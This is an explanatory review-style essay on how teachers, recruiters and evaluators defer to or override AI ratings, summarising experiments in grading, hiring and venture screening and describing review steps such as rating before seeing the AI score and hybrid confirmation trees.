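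Some of this apparent deference may have had other causes. No group marked the exercise without an AI suggestion, so nobody knows how many teachers would have given the better script a 6 or 7 anyway. Several teachers commented that they allow for circumstances such as illness or a difficult home when they grade, which could also explain some generous marks for the weaker script. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*) have registered a further trial in which one group gets no AI input and another sees an explanation with the AI's mark.

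The headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* overstates the results. The effect appeared only for harsh marks, and teachers can evidently leave an AI's mistake uncorrected even when they distrust it. Their own answers suggest that they trusted AI less than a colleague. They rated the source of the mark less favourably when they believed it was an AI, and their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5.

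The label made a clear difference among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated their technological skills highly, and little or none among the others. Megalokonomou called this "counterintuitive and concerning" in the university's article, because such teachers are often the ones who promote AI in schools. The paper's claims are more cautious, since the estimates for some of these groups overlap. It is also odd that humanities teachers left more of the AI's harsh marks uncorrected, given one teacher's comment that AI is fair and accurate in science subjects but no good at grading in the humanities.

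The checklist of correct and incorrect answers made the fair mark easy to work out, so these teachers did not need the AI's suggestion to find it. In ordinary marking, a teacher has to read the essay to discover that a suggested 5 is wrong. Goulas and colleagues think ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could increase reliance on the AI or prompt more independent judgment. The exercise also had no consequences for a real student. The median teacher spent about seven minutes on the whole survey, for which the researchers donated €0.50 to charity.

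### Biased recommendations in a hiring task

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied whether people would correct an AI that preferred applicants of one race. They used data from 528 people in the United States, whom they recruited through an online research platform. The participants were not professional recruiters, though about two in five said they had a little experience hiring or managing employees.

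In each of four rounds, participants received a job description and five resumes and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all with similar qualifications. The resumes indicated race through names and membership of student and cultural associations. The fifth applicant was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. Each remaining round therefore included two choices from one group and one from the other.

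The first round had no AI recommendations. In the other rounds, the researchers made up the recommendations. One set was balanced, one was moderately biased, and one recommended every applicant from one group and none from the other.

| Recommendations | White majority chosen, high-paid jobs | White majority chosen, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| White applicants only | 90% | 85% |
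| Non-white applicants only | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed the recommendations even more closely when the bias was milder. The researchers set the level of this milder bias by testing three real language models on resumes. When the AI favoured white applicants for high-paid jobs in 74% of cases, participants did so in 75%.

The 90% figure does not measure how often people accept bad advice. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so none of them was clearly the wrong choice, and a participant who gave the AI very little weight might still have used it to break a tie. The AI never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the experiment cannot show whether participants would have followed a recommendation to choose someone worse. Participants chose the unqualified applicant in 15% of all rounds, which suggests that some were not reading carefully.

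A recruiter who lets a biased tool break every tie will produce a discriminatory set of interviews, even though she could defend each choice separately. She may be unable to notice the bias from one shortlist, because an unbiased tool would sometimes recommend two white applicants too. To detect the bias, an employer would have to count the recommendations over many vacancies.

Having a low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. When the AI recommended only non-white applicants for high-paid jobs, participants who called its recommendations poor were still 45% less likely to favour white applicants than without AI. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant hardly changed their choices when the AI's extreme bias matched racial stereotypes about which jobs people do, but changed them a great deal when it went against those stereotypes. These comparisons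 were exploratory, and participants gave their opinions after making their choices.

The experiment also tested a possible remedy, the implicit association test. Test-takers sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and researchers treat differences in speed as signs of unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status. Some participants took the test before screening the resumes and others afterwards. Those who took it first were up to 13% more likely to make choices that went against the stereotypes, such as favouring Black or Hispanic applicants for high-paid jobs.

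That result is weak. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and participants' test scores did not help predict their choices. The significant link was between when people took the test and the status of the job, whatever the AI recommended. This is not good evidence that taking the test would make a recruiter defer less to a biased tool, though it may have made participants think about stereotypes.

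### When the AI gives reasons

The best evidence from product evaluation concerns early-stage ventures. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds businesses and other projects with a social purpose. They randomly selected 48 of the 531 applications to its 2024 health equity challenge. The evaluators were 156 students and 72 experts (Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates), who had two and a half minutes to pass or fail each application.

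OpenAI's GPT-4 had already assessed every application against the programme's five criteria. Screeners regarded three of these as factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, and two as matters of judgment, such as whether the application was good enough for outside review. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendations alone, or its recommendations with written reasons of around 200 words. The table shows the percentage of applications that evaluators passed.

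| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on factual criteria | 41% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Fail on matters of judgment | 76% | 56% | 45% |

Evaluators moved toward GPT-4's recommendations in every row of the table, but its written reasons made a difference only when it recommended a fail on a matter of judgment. In those cases, the recommendation alone turned a net 27% or so of passes into fails, and adding the reasons raised this to 42%. Experts and students responded similarly to both kinds of fail. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, covers 3,002 decisions and reports that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations.

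A likely explanation is that evaluators can check the application for a prototype, so an argument about whether there is one adds little. But no passage in the application settles whether it deserves a reviewer's time, so a fluent argument may be the most definite thing evaluators have to go on. Time may also have played a part, since a 200-word rationale takes most of a minute to read, a large share of two and a half minutes. However, the researchers did not assign the type of failure at random, so applications that fail on judgment may differ from the others in other ways.

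Whether the evaluators relied on GPT-4 too much depends on whether its recommendations were better than their own judgment. GPT-4 passed 42% of the applications, while unaided evaluators passed 68%, partly because the researchers set GPT-4's threshold to match Solve's aim of rejecting more than half. In the earlier version, evaluators who saw only the recommendations chose better applications, according to outside judges, than those who also saw reasons or had no AI. In the later version, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but adding reasons brought no further improvement.

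Lane and colleagues also found signs that written reasons may lead people to reject unconventional applications with high potential. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes research in which such explanations suppressed "productive overrides", where a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation. A team choosing among bicycle lights has the same reason to be wary of asking a chatbot to justify its scores, especially on questions of taste.

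#### Persuasion and accuracy

An explanation that makes people follow an AI more often will help them when the AI is right and hurt them when it is wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured both effects in an experiment where 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was incorrect.

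The two effects are nearly the same size, so they would cancel out only if the AI were right about half the time. If the AI were right in 80% of cases and the effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy by about 2.5 points (0.8 × 4.3 − 0.2 × 4.6). Explanations can therefore improve average accuracy without helping people tell good advice from bad. But when the AI misjudges a student or applicant, an explanation makes the person reviewing the case less likely to notice.

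Explanations work better when they make the advice easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos (2022) used mazes, with an AI that predicted the correct exit. One kind of explanation highlighted the AI's route on the maze, which took much less effort to check than a written description that participants had to match to the maze. In marking, the equivalent of the highlighted route would be pointing to the sentence that earned or lost a mark. A general paragraph about the essay's "limited analysis" is closer to the written description, but may not contain anything specific to check.

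### Anchoring, effort, competence and responsibility

These experiments show that people moved toward the advice, but they provide much weaker evidence about why. One possible cause is anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls people's judgments toward it, regardless of what they think of its source. In the Greek experiment, every teacher saw a 5, labeled as coming from either a colleague or an AI, so anchoring on that number cannot by itself explain the effect of the label. Anchoring may explain some of the error that remained under both labels, but measuring its effect would require a group that saw no mark or a different one.

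People may also accept wrong ratings because checking takes effort. A teacher can accept a suggested mark in a second but may need several minutes to find out that it is wrong. Checking also finds fewer errors as the tool improves. If each check takes two minutes, a careful reviewer finds an error on average every 20 minutes when one rating in ten is wrong, but only every six hours and 40 minutes when one in 200 is wrong.

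Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports an economic argument that the pay needed to keep reviewers consistently careful rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, so an organisation might rationally choose a less reliable tool because it keeps people more engaged. The HBS AI Institute draws a similar lesson from Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment on how recruiters respond to better AI assistance, warning that the joint performance of people and AI may not improve in step with the AI's accuracy.

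Vasconcelos varied the effort people needed to use an explanation, whereas Lane and colleagues only observed effort in the venture study, by recording mouse clicks. Among evaluators who saw written reasons, those who clicked more were more likely to overrule GPT-4's factual failures. They may have found mistakes by reading more closely, or they may have already disagreed and gone looking for support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Gajos (2021) suggests that people rarely think through each recommendation and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI. This is why some proposed remedies require people to think before they accept a recommendation.

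After teachers gave their marks, Goulas and colleagues surveyed them, asking them to rate the person or AI behind the 5 on ability, responsibility and three other qualities. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. The figures add up to more than 100% because the analysis considered each quality separately, and teachers who rated the source highly on one quality tended to rate it highly on the others.

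The account of competence is also inconsistent. The researchers write that teachers let the harsh AI marks stand because the AI label went with higher perceived ability, but they also report that teachers rated the human marker's ability higher than the AI's in both the harsh and lenient cases. The statistical result could arise because the label raised teachers' opinion of the source and a higher opinion led to larger errors. It could also arise because the label lowered their opinion and a lower opinion went with larger errors, perhaps because those teachers took the exercise less seriously. A teacher who had just decided to keep the 5 might also have justified her decision by rating its source as more able.

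On responsibility, the survey asked teachers how they saw the source of the mark, but a teacher may consider an AI grader accountable without feeling any less accountable herself. None of these experiments randomly varied who had to answer for the decision, for example by telling some evaluators they must defend it to the student or applicant. Shifted responsibility therefore remains a plausible explanation that these studies have hardly tested.

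### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two earlier papers seem to conflict. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment.

Both findings can be true, because the first concerns people who have seen an algorithm fail. The Greek teachers had no record of the AI's past marks, and participants in the hiring experiment had only a few rounds to form an opinion. Both groups had less reason for aversion than people who have spent months using a tool and finding its mistakes. The Greek experiment also measured whether teachers corrected the mistake in front of them, whereas aversion concerns what they do with the tool's later advice. A teacher could miss several of a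 tool's errors, hear about one from a parent, and then ignore its accurate marks for the rest of the year.

People's opinions of AI can also differ from how they use its ratings. The Greek teachers, and the participants in the hiring experiment who called the recommendations poor, would have looked averse to algorithms in an opinion poll, but their decisions deferred to the AI more than their opinions suggested.

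Goulas and colleagues suggest that the direction of the error matters too, because people may take harshness as a sign of competence. The venture study gives this idea little support. Evaluators with AI were more likely to reject applications, but GPT-4 recommended rejecting more than half of them. When it recommended a pass, the pass rate rose from 78% to 88%, which means that nearly half of the applications that unaided evaluators would have failed became passes. By that measure, GPT-4's favourable recommendations were about as influential as its unfavourable ones.

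The designs of these experiments also made overreliance easier to find than underreliance. The hiring recommendations were either neutral or biased, and every suggested mark in the Greek experiment was wrong. A teacher who would reject any AI mark on principle, even an accurate one, could therefore have achieved a perfect result in the Greek experiment. To detect algorithm aversion, researchers must also show people accurate ratings and count how many they reject. Underreliance does happen outside experiments, as when the city of Flint gave up an effective tool for finding defective water pipes.

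## What happened when AI ratings advised or replaced evaluators

A field experiment at a non-profit organisation in Ghana provides evidence of underreliance and the harm it can do. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) randomly assigned 697 applications for the organisation's teaching fellowship to one of three arrangements: people graded them alone, people graded them with GPT-4's advice, or GPT-4's grades were used without human input.

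### A teaching fellowship in Ghana

The organisation places recent graduates in poor rural schools for two years. Applicants answer six essay questions, and evaluators (staff or former fellows) grade each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric. Anyone with a total of at least 18 gets an invitation to a day of exercises, group work, mock teaching and an interview. Anyone who averages at least 50 out of 100 that day gets an offer.

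In the assisted group, evaluators graded each answer, saw GPT-4's grade, and then entered a final grade. For half of these applications, they also saw GPT-4's reasons. The people who ran the assessment day had not graded the essays and did not know which grading arrangement each applicant had come through.

| | People alone | People with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 194 | 328 | 175 |
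| Invited to the assessment day | 59% | 66% | 93% |
| Attended | 28% | 33% | 48% |
| Received an offer | 21% | 25% | 39% |
| Accepted it | 15% | 16% | 26% |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, GPT-4 alone raised the hiring rate by 10.9 percentage points, or 73%. Because there were only 129 hires in total, this estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, roughly 2 to 19 points. GPT-4 assistance raised the rate by 1.9 points, which chance could easily explain, and made grading 13% to 17% slower.

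### Why the evaluators overrode GPT-4

Evaluators' first grades matched GPT-4's for 36% of the answers, not much lower than the 44% match between two evaluators who graded the same answer. GPT-4 gave 56% of the answers a higher grade than the evaluator did and only 8% a lower one. When evaluators' first grades differed from GPT-4's, their final grades still differed 81% of the time, and usually they kept their first grade.

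Because the evaluators recorded a first grade, the published figures allow a rough estimate of their weight of advice. It was about 0.2 when GPT-4 was more generous than they were and about 0.6 when it was harsher. This pattern fits a suggestion by the researchers in the Greek marking experiment that people may take harshness as a sign of competence. Because GPT-4 was a generous grader, a lower grade from it may also have warned evaluators that they had missed something.

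Awuah and colleagues attribute much of the overriding to ChatGPT, which had become widely available a few months before applications opened. Detection software classed 45% of the answers as AI-written, and 60% of applicants had submitted at least one. The rubric did not penalise AI-written answers. At first, evaluators gave them about the same bonus as GPT-4 did, but they grew more sceptical and roughly halved it over time. GPT-4 kept to the rubric, and evaluators overrode it more and more on these answers. Its written reasons persuaded them only when the applicant seemed to have written the answer.

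The suspicion was understandable, but it led to worse results for the organisation. Among applications that seemed to be entirely AI-written, about 43% led to an offer when GPT-4 graded alone, compared with 20% when people graded alone and 16% when they had GPT-4's advice. There were only 220 such applications, and applicants chose whether to use ChatGPT, so other differences between them could have affected the results.

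Scepticism about AI writing also does not explain most of the overrides. Even on answers that the software did not class as AI-written, evaluators rejected 77% of the GPT-4 grades that differed from their own. They may have thought GPT-4 graded too generously, or been reluctant to change a grade they had just entered.

### Better judgment or a lower bar

The organisation used the same passing total of 18 for everyone, although GPT-4 graded much more leniently. Because offers depended on reaching a fixed score on the assessment day, not on beating other applicants, inviting the remaining 7% of GPT-4's group might have increased the number of offers but could not have reduced it. Inviting everyone without grading essays might have produced as many hires as GPT-4 did, but the experiment didn't test this.

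That policy would have been expensive, and Awuah and colleagues accept that their results might differ where interviewing a weak candidate costs more. An employer with limited interview places needs to know which applicants are strongest. Among roughly the 50 highest-graded applicants in each group, where leniency made no difference to who was invited, 32% received an offer when people had graded alone. The rate was 17 percentage points higher when GPT-4 had graded alone. GPT-4's grades also predicted scores on the assessment day better than the evaluators' first grades did, so its advantage did not come only from letting more people through.

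This comparison weakens the case against AI assistance. The top 50 in the assisted group did 8 points better than the top 50 graded by people alone, though the assisted group's difference from either of the other groups could be due to chance. Much of the apparent disadvantage of keeping people involved may have come from their stricter grading, which the organisation could have offset by lowering the total score needed to pass.

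An offer shows that an applicant impressed the assessors, but not whether she later taught well. The results also come from one employer in one year and from a March 2023 version of GPT-4.

Earlier research on a conventional hiring test used an outcome closer to performance, which was how long people stayed in the job. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who overrode the test's algorithmic score hired people who stayed for less time than those the algorithm would have selected. Staying is an imperfect sign of a good hire, since people can stay in a job and do it badly. But if the managers had been using private knowledge about the applicants, it should have helped them find people who would stay.

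### When the AI conducts the interview

GPT-4 read the same essays as the Ghanaian evaluators, but in the experiments by Aka and colleagues, the AI also gathered new evidence. The recruitment platform micro1 uses a language model to interview applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, with follow-up questions and, for technical jobs, a short coding task. The AI then rates each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and gives an overall score out of 100. A recruiter uses this report to make a shortlist. A hiring manager who has not seen the report then interviews the finalists and decides.

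One experiment covered 1,108 people who had completed the AI interview for four technical jobs. All the recruiters had each person's resume and a keyword-based score for it, but only some saw the report. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed the hiring manager's interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. With only 140 finalists, the true difference could be from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

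The report included a link to the transcript and video, but recruiters rarely use it in practice. They largely took the AI's ratings on trust, and still chose better finalists by the manager's standard. The ratings probably helped because they contained information that the recruiters' own documents did not. In a companion experiment, 21% of applicants who finished the interview had listed a required skill on their resume but showed no proficiency in it, according to the AI. An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether applicants had shown a skill. A rating based on new evidence is also less likely to repeat the recruiter's own mistakes.

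The companion experiment tested the AI interview as an entry requirement for a junior developer job with 34,493 applicants. Recruiters in each group chose 35 finalists. In the group with the AI interview, 19 finalists passed the manager's interview, compared with 12 in the other group. Without adjustment for the candidates' characteristics, this difference could be due to chance. Recruiters could shortlist anyone, but they concentrated on applicants who had finished and passed the AI interview. The AI had passed 287 of more than 25,000 people, so its rating accounted for most of the selection.

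Three-quarters of those invited never completed the AI interview. Aka and colleagues found signs that those who completed it were more serious about finding a job, which may account for part of the gain. They also cite an American experiment by Avery and colleagues in which requiring an AI-scored interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53% and deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. An employer that looks only at its finalists would not notice that these applicants had dropped out. Two of the Aka paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1. Neither experiment tracked how the finalists performed at work.

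#### An AI interviewer with no say in the rating

In a much larger experiment, AI interviewed job applicants but did not rate them, so the results are not evidence about AI ratings. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm that received about 70,000 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Either a recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each applicant, and some applicants could choose. Human recruiters then scored every interview and made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

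Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a recruiter. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed a month later, which suggests that the higher offer rate did not reflect lower standards. A revised version of the paper by Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also reports that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

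The AI's interviews covered more topics on average, and the researchers attribute the gains mainly to more consistent questioning. Recruiters scored the AI-led interviews higher than their own, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test when deciding. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7% of interviews. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI-led interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

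These average gains don't show that a process is fair to every group. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, describes an audit by Galdón-Clavell of about 497,000 records from a semi-automated public employment service. Groups fared about equally overall, which hid disparities by salary, age and combinations of characteristics.

### Feedback on student essays

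Teaching assistants at the University of Michigan were much more willing to accept an AI's judgments than the Ghanaian evaluators were. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 assistants. For each item in a detailed rubric, the tool highlights the relevant sentences in an essay, judges whether the student has met the requirement and drafts a comment. The assistant can change the judgment and must insert or write every comment the student receives.

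Students submitted a draft, received feedback and revised it. For half of them, assistants wrote the feedback with FeedbackWriter on the first assignment and without it on the second, and the order was reversed for the other half. Assistants kept 88.7% of the tool's rubric judgments. After adjustment for draft quality, revised essays scored about 5 percentage points higher with FeedbackWriter, which is roughly two more rubric items, or half a standard deviation. Using the tool did not save the assistants any time.

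The trial measured feedback and revision, not the fairness of grades. The gain in revision is less certain than it looks, because Lu and colleagues scored the essays with GPT-4o, using the same rubric-based method as the tool. If the model misapplied a requirement, a student who revised to match the error would have gained marks. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 84.6% of the model's judgments. After revising, the students also took a test, which assistants marked without knowing who had received which feedback. The two groups did equally well. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* quotes one of the researchers as saying that such tools "can help students learn more effectively", but the test results do not support that claim.

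The 88.7% figure does not show that the assistants relied on the model appropriately. The expert disagreed with about 15% of the model's judgments, whereas the assistants changed 11%. This gap is what one would expect if the assistants missed some errors, but it is weak evidence because the two figures come from different sets of essays. Assistants said it was easier to notice when the tool wrongly marked a requirement as missing than when it wrongly marked one as met.

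The assistants made more than four corrections per essay on the first assignment but fewer than one on the second. Lu and colleagues credit a more explicit rubric, which is plausible, but the assistants may also have been checking less carefully by then. Their scores agreed more closely with each other when they used the tool, perhaps partly because they accepted the same mistakes from it.

### Ideas and products

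The venture-screening experiment described in the previous section did not track which ventures attracted customers or survived. Jabarian and Henkel mention a study by Otis and colleagues that did measure business results and found that AI advice had uneven effects on entrepreneurs' revenues and profits. But those entrepreneurs were getting advice on running their existing businesses, not choosing which ventures to back.

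A company that launches many cheap products could run the missing test itself. Suppose an online shop has 200 poster designs and space to sell 100. It could randomly divide the designs into two sets, have its staff choose 50 from one set unaided and 50 from the other with AI scores, and compare sales. Adding a third set, with the AI choosing alone, would show whether the staff's judgment added anything. The bicycle-light team can't run this test because it is building only one prototype.

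### What the average over many experiments means

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If one group averages 65, another averages 60 and the standard deviation is 10, g is 0.5.

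| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people did better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
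| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. A school that has to keep a person in charge will care most about the comparison with people alone. A school that is free to choose between a teacher and a tool should look at the comparison with the better of the two, though this assumes that somebody knows in advance which one that is.

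The Ghanaian results fit this pattern. On the same scale, the hiring rate for assisted evaluators was about 0.04 above that of evaluators working alone and 0.25 below GPT-4's. The Michigan trial and the AI-interview experiments had no group in which the AI decided alone, so their gains belong with the first row and do not contradict the average loss in the second.

The average also covers very different results. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same screen layout and an AI with the same 73% accuracy on different tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

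People seem to have been better at choosing between their own judgment and the AI's with the birds than with the hotel reviews. When only one of the two was right, people sided with the right answer in about 60% of the hotel review cases, compared with 69% if they had always trusted the AI. With the birds, they did so in about 86% of such cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. These estimates assume that the people and the AI made their mistakes independently. Averaging the two tasks would hide this difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

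An employer or school therefore cannot use the −0.23 to predict its own result. It needs to know how its evaluators and its tool each perform alone, and whether the evaluators can recognise the tool's mistakes. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed the pooled results. Most of the experiments predate the wide use of language models, and many took place on researchers' own platforms rather than at work.

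In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues think it might work better to divide the work in advance and give the AI only the parts it clearly does better. The AI interviewer in the Philippines worked roughly this way, asking the questions and leaving the judgment to recruiters. Only three of the pooled experiments divided the work like this. Their average effect was +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss.

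## Review steps that keep human judgment independent

Recruiters who make the final decision, as they did at the firm in the Philippines, may still not judge independently. An organisation can protect their judgment with checkpoints, fixed steps at which a person must judge, confirm or correct before the process continues. Some checkpoints are weak, such as a box marked "I have reviewed this mark", which a teacher can tick without opening the essay. Better ones collect a judgment from someone who hasn't seen the AI rating, or direct people's time to the cases where they are most likely to improve on that rating.

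### Before anyone uses the tool

The organisation first has to decide which judgments people will make without AI. In *CoGrader*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed six university instructors who grade project reports. All were open to using AI, and most wanted to keep control of key parts of grading. The instructors usually skim all the reports, pick a few as benchmarks, and revisit earlier grades as their view of the class changes.

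The researchers then built a tool that changes this order. The AI scores every report, the instructor uses its scores and comments to help choose the benchmarks, and the AI grades every report again against them. Instructors can change any grade, and the researchers report that instructors liked the tool and graded more consistently with it. But the benchmarks set the standard for the whole class, and an instructor who picks them from a scored list may adopt the AI's criteria for a good report. Choosing the benchmarks before the AI runs would avoid this, though the instructor would have to skim the reports herself. Similarly, a hiring manager could write down the job requirements before anyone asks a chatbot to draft them.

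The next step is to test the AI tool on local cases, one rubric criterion at a time. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites research on 21 aspects of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.86. A school might find a similar spread and let the tool rate grammar while teachers rate argument. Kim also criticises the habit of testing a tool on whatever items are at hand and discarding the human ratings once agreement passes some threshold. A random sample of last year's essays makes a better calibration set than forty essays that one teacher had already typed up.

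The result holds only for the model version and prompt the school tested. The school should record both, lock the version if the provider allows it, and rescore some old essays after any update.

Finally, evaluators should agree on a rule for handling disagreements with the AI before they see any. A department might average the teacher's and the tool's marks if they are within 15 points of each other, and otherwise send the work to another marker. A teacher who decides case by case can favor students she likes by choosing whichever mark is higher.

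All this takes staff time before the tool has saved any. It also protects only against problems that the test cases contain.

### Rating first, then seeing the AI rating

The simplest checkpoint during use is to hide the AI rating until the evaluator has entered her own. This prevents the AI rating from anchoring her first judgment and records what she thought unaided.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think: they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

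| | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Designs that made people think | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the three designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, this implies that people using these designs were right slightly less often when the AI was right (roughly 67% compared with 72%). That may be worthwhile for a school that most wants to catch the AI's mistakes. The experiment found no significant difference between the three designs, so it doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

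The designs had other drawbacks. Participants found them more complex, and people tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the system less. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got both the ingredient and the substitute right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

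Rating first can also make people cling to their own judgment. The Ghanaian evaluators rated first, and they usually kept their own grades even though GPT-4's were the better guide. An evaluator in a hurry can also bypass this step by entering a placeholder and then copying the AI's rating. A column of identical first marks, such as all 60s, would reveal this.

### Combining ratings that stay separate

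An organisation can hide the AI rating from the evaluator and combine it with her own by a fixed rule, such as a weighted average for scores, instead of relying on her to weigh it. For yes/no decisions, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "hybrid confirmation tree". A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. Every final decision is therefore one that a person reached without the AI's influence.

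Berger and colleagues compared this method with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, containing over 41,000 human decisions about skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, online reviews, news headlines and the risk of rearrest. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average gain of about 4.5 points.

The difference arose in the roughly one-third of cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. In a typical 100 cases, they disagreed on 34, and the AI was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. People who received advice adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and kept their own answer in 80% of those where it was wrong, so they decided 17 or 18 of the 34 correctly. The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong, so they decided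 21 correctly.

The tree therefore does well only if the AI is usually right. It was about 10 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, the tree would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%.

Take again the recruiter who is right about 70% of applicants and the tool that is right about 80%. If all mistakes are independent and an equally good recruiter breaks the ties, the tree's accuracy is

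0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 82.6%

The three terms cover the applicants that both the first recruiter and the tool judge correctly, those that only the recruiter judges correctly, and those that only the tool judges correctly. A single recruiter who handled advice like the people in the ten datasets would be right about 75% of the time. But real mistakes are not independent, because a case that misleads the tool often misleads people too. If the tie-breakers were right as often as those in the datasets, the tree's accuracy would fall to about 80%, no better than following the tool every time.

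The tree's accuracy depends heavily on the tie-breaker's. With a first judge of middling ability, a highly accurate tie-breaker made the tree 9.7 points more accurate than AI advice, and a poor one made it 3.3 points less accurate, so an employer should give this job to its best recruiter. Where AI advice came with explanations, the tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people's unaided accuracy was only 51%.

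None of the data came from grading, hiring or product evaluation. Berger and colleagues also paired people's existing judgments, so nobody served as a tie-breaker. Someone who knows that a case is disputed may take more care, or may guess that one of the conflicting judgments came from the AI.

The main drawback is that 22% to 49% of cases take a second person's time. That is still less work than having several people judge every case. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper on the method, reports that the method needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a majority vote among people and was up to 10 points more accurate.

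#### Double marking with a third reader

Essay-testing programmes have long used a similar arrangement for scores. Two people mark each essay without seeing each other's marks, and if the marks differ by more than a set amount, a third person reads it. A school can replace one of the first two markers with an AI tool.

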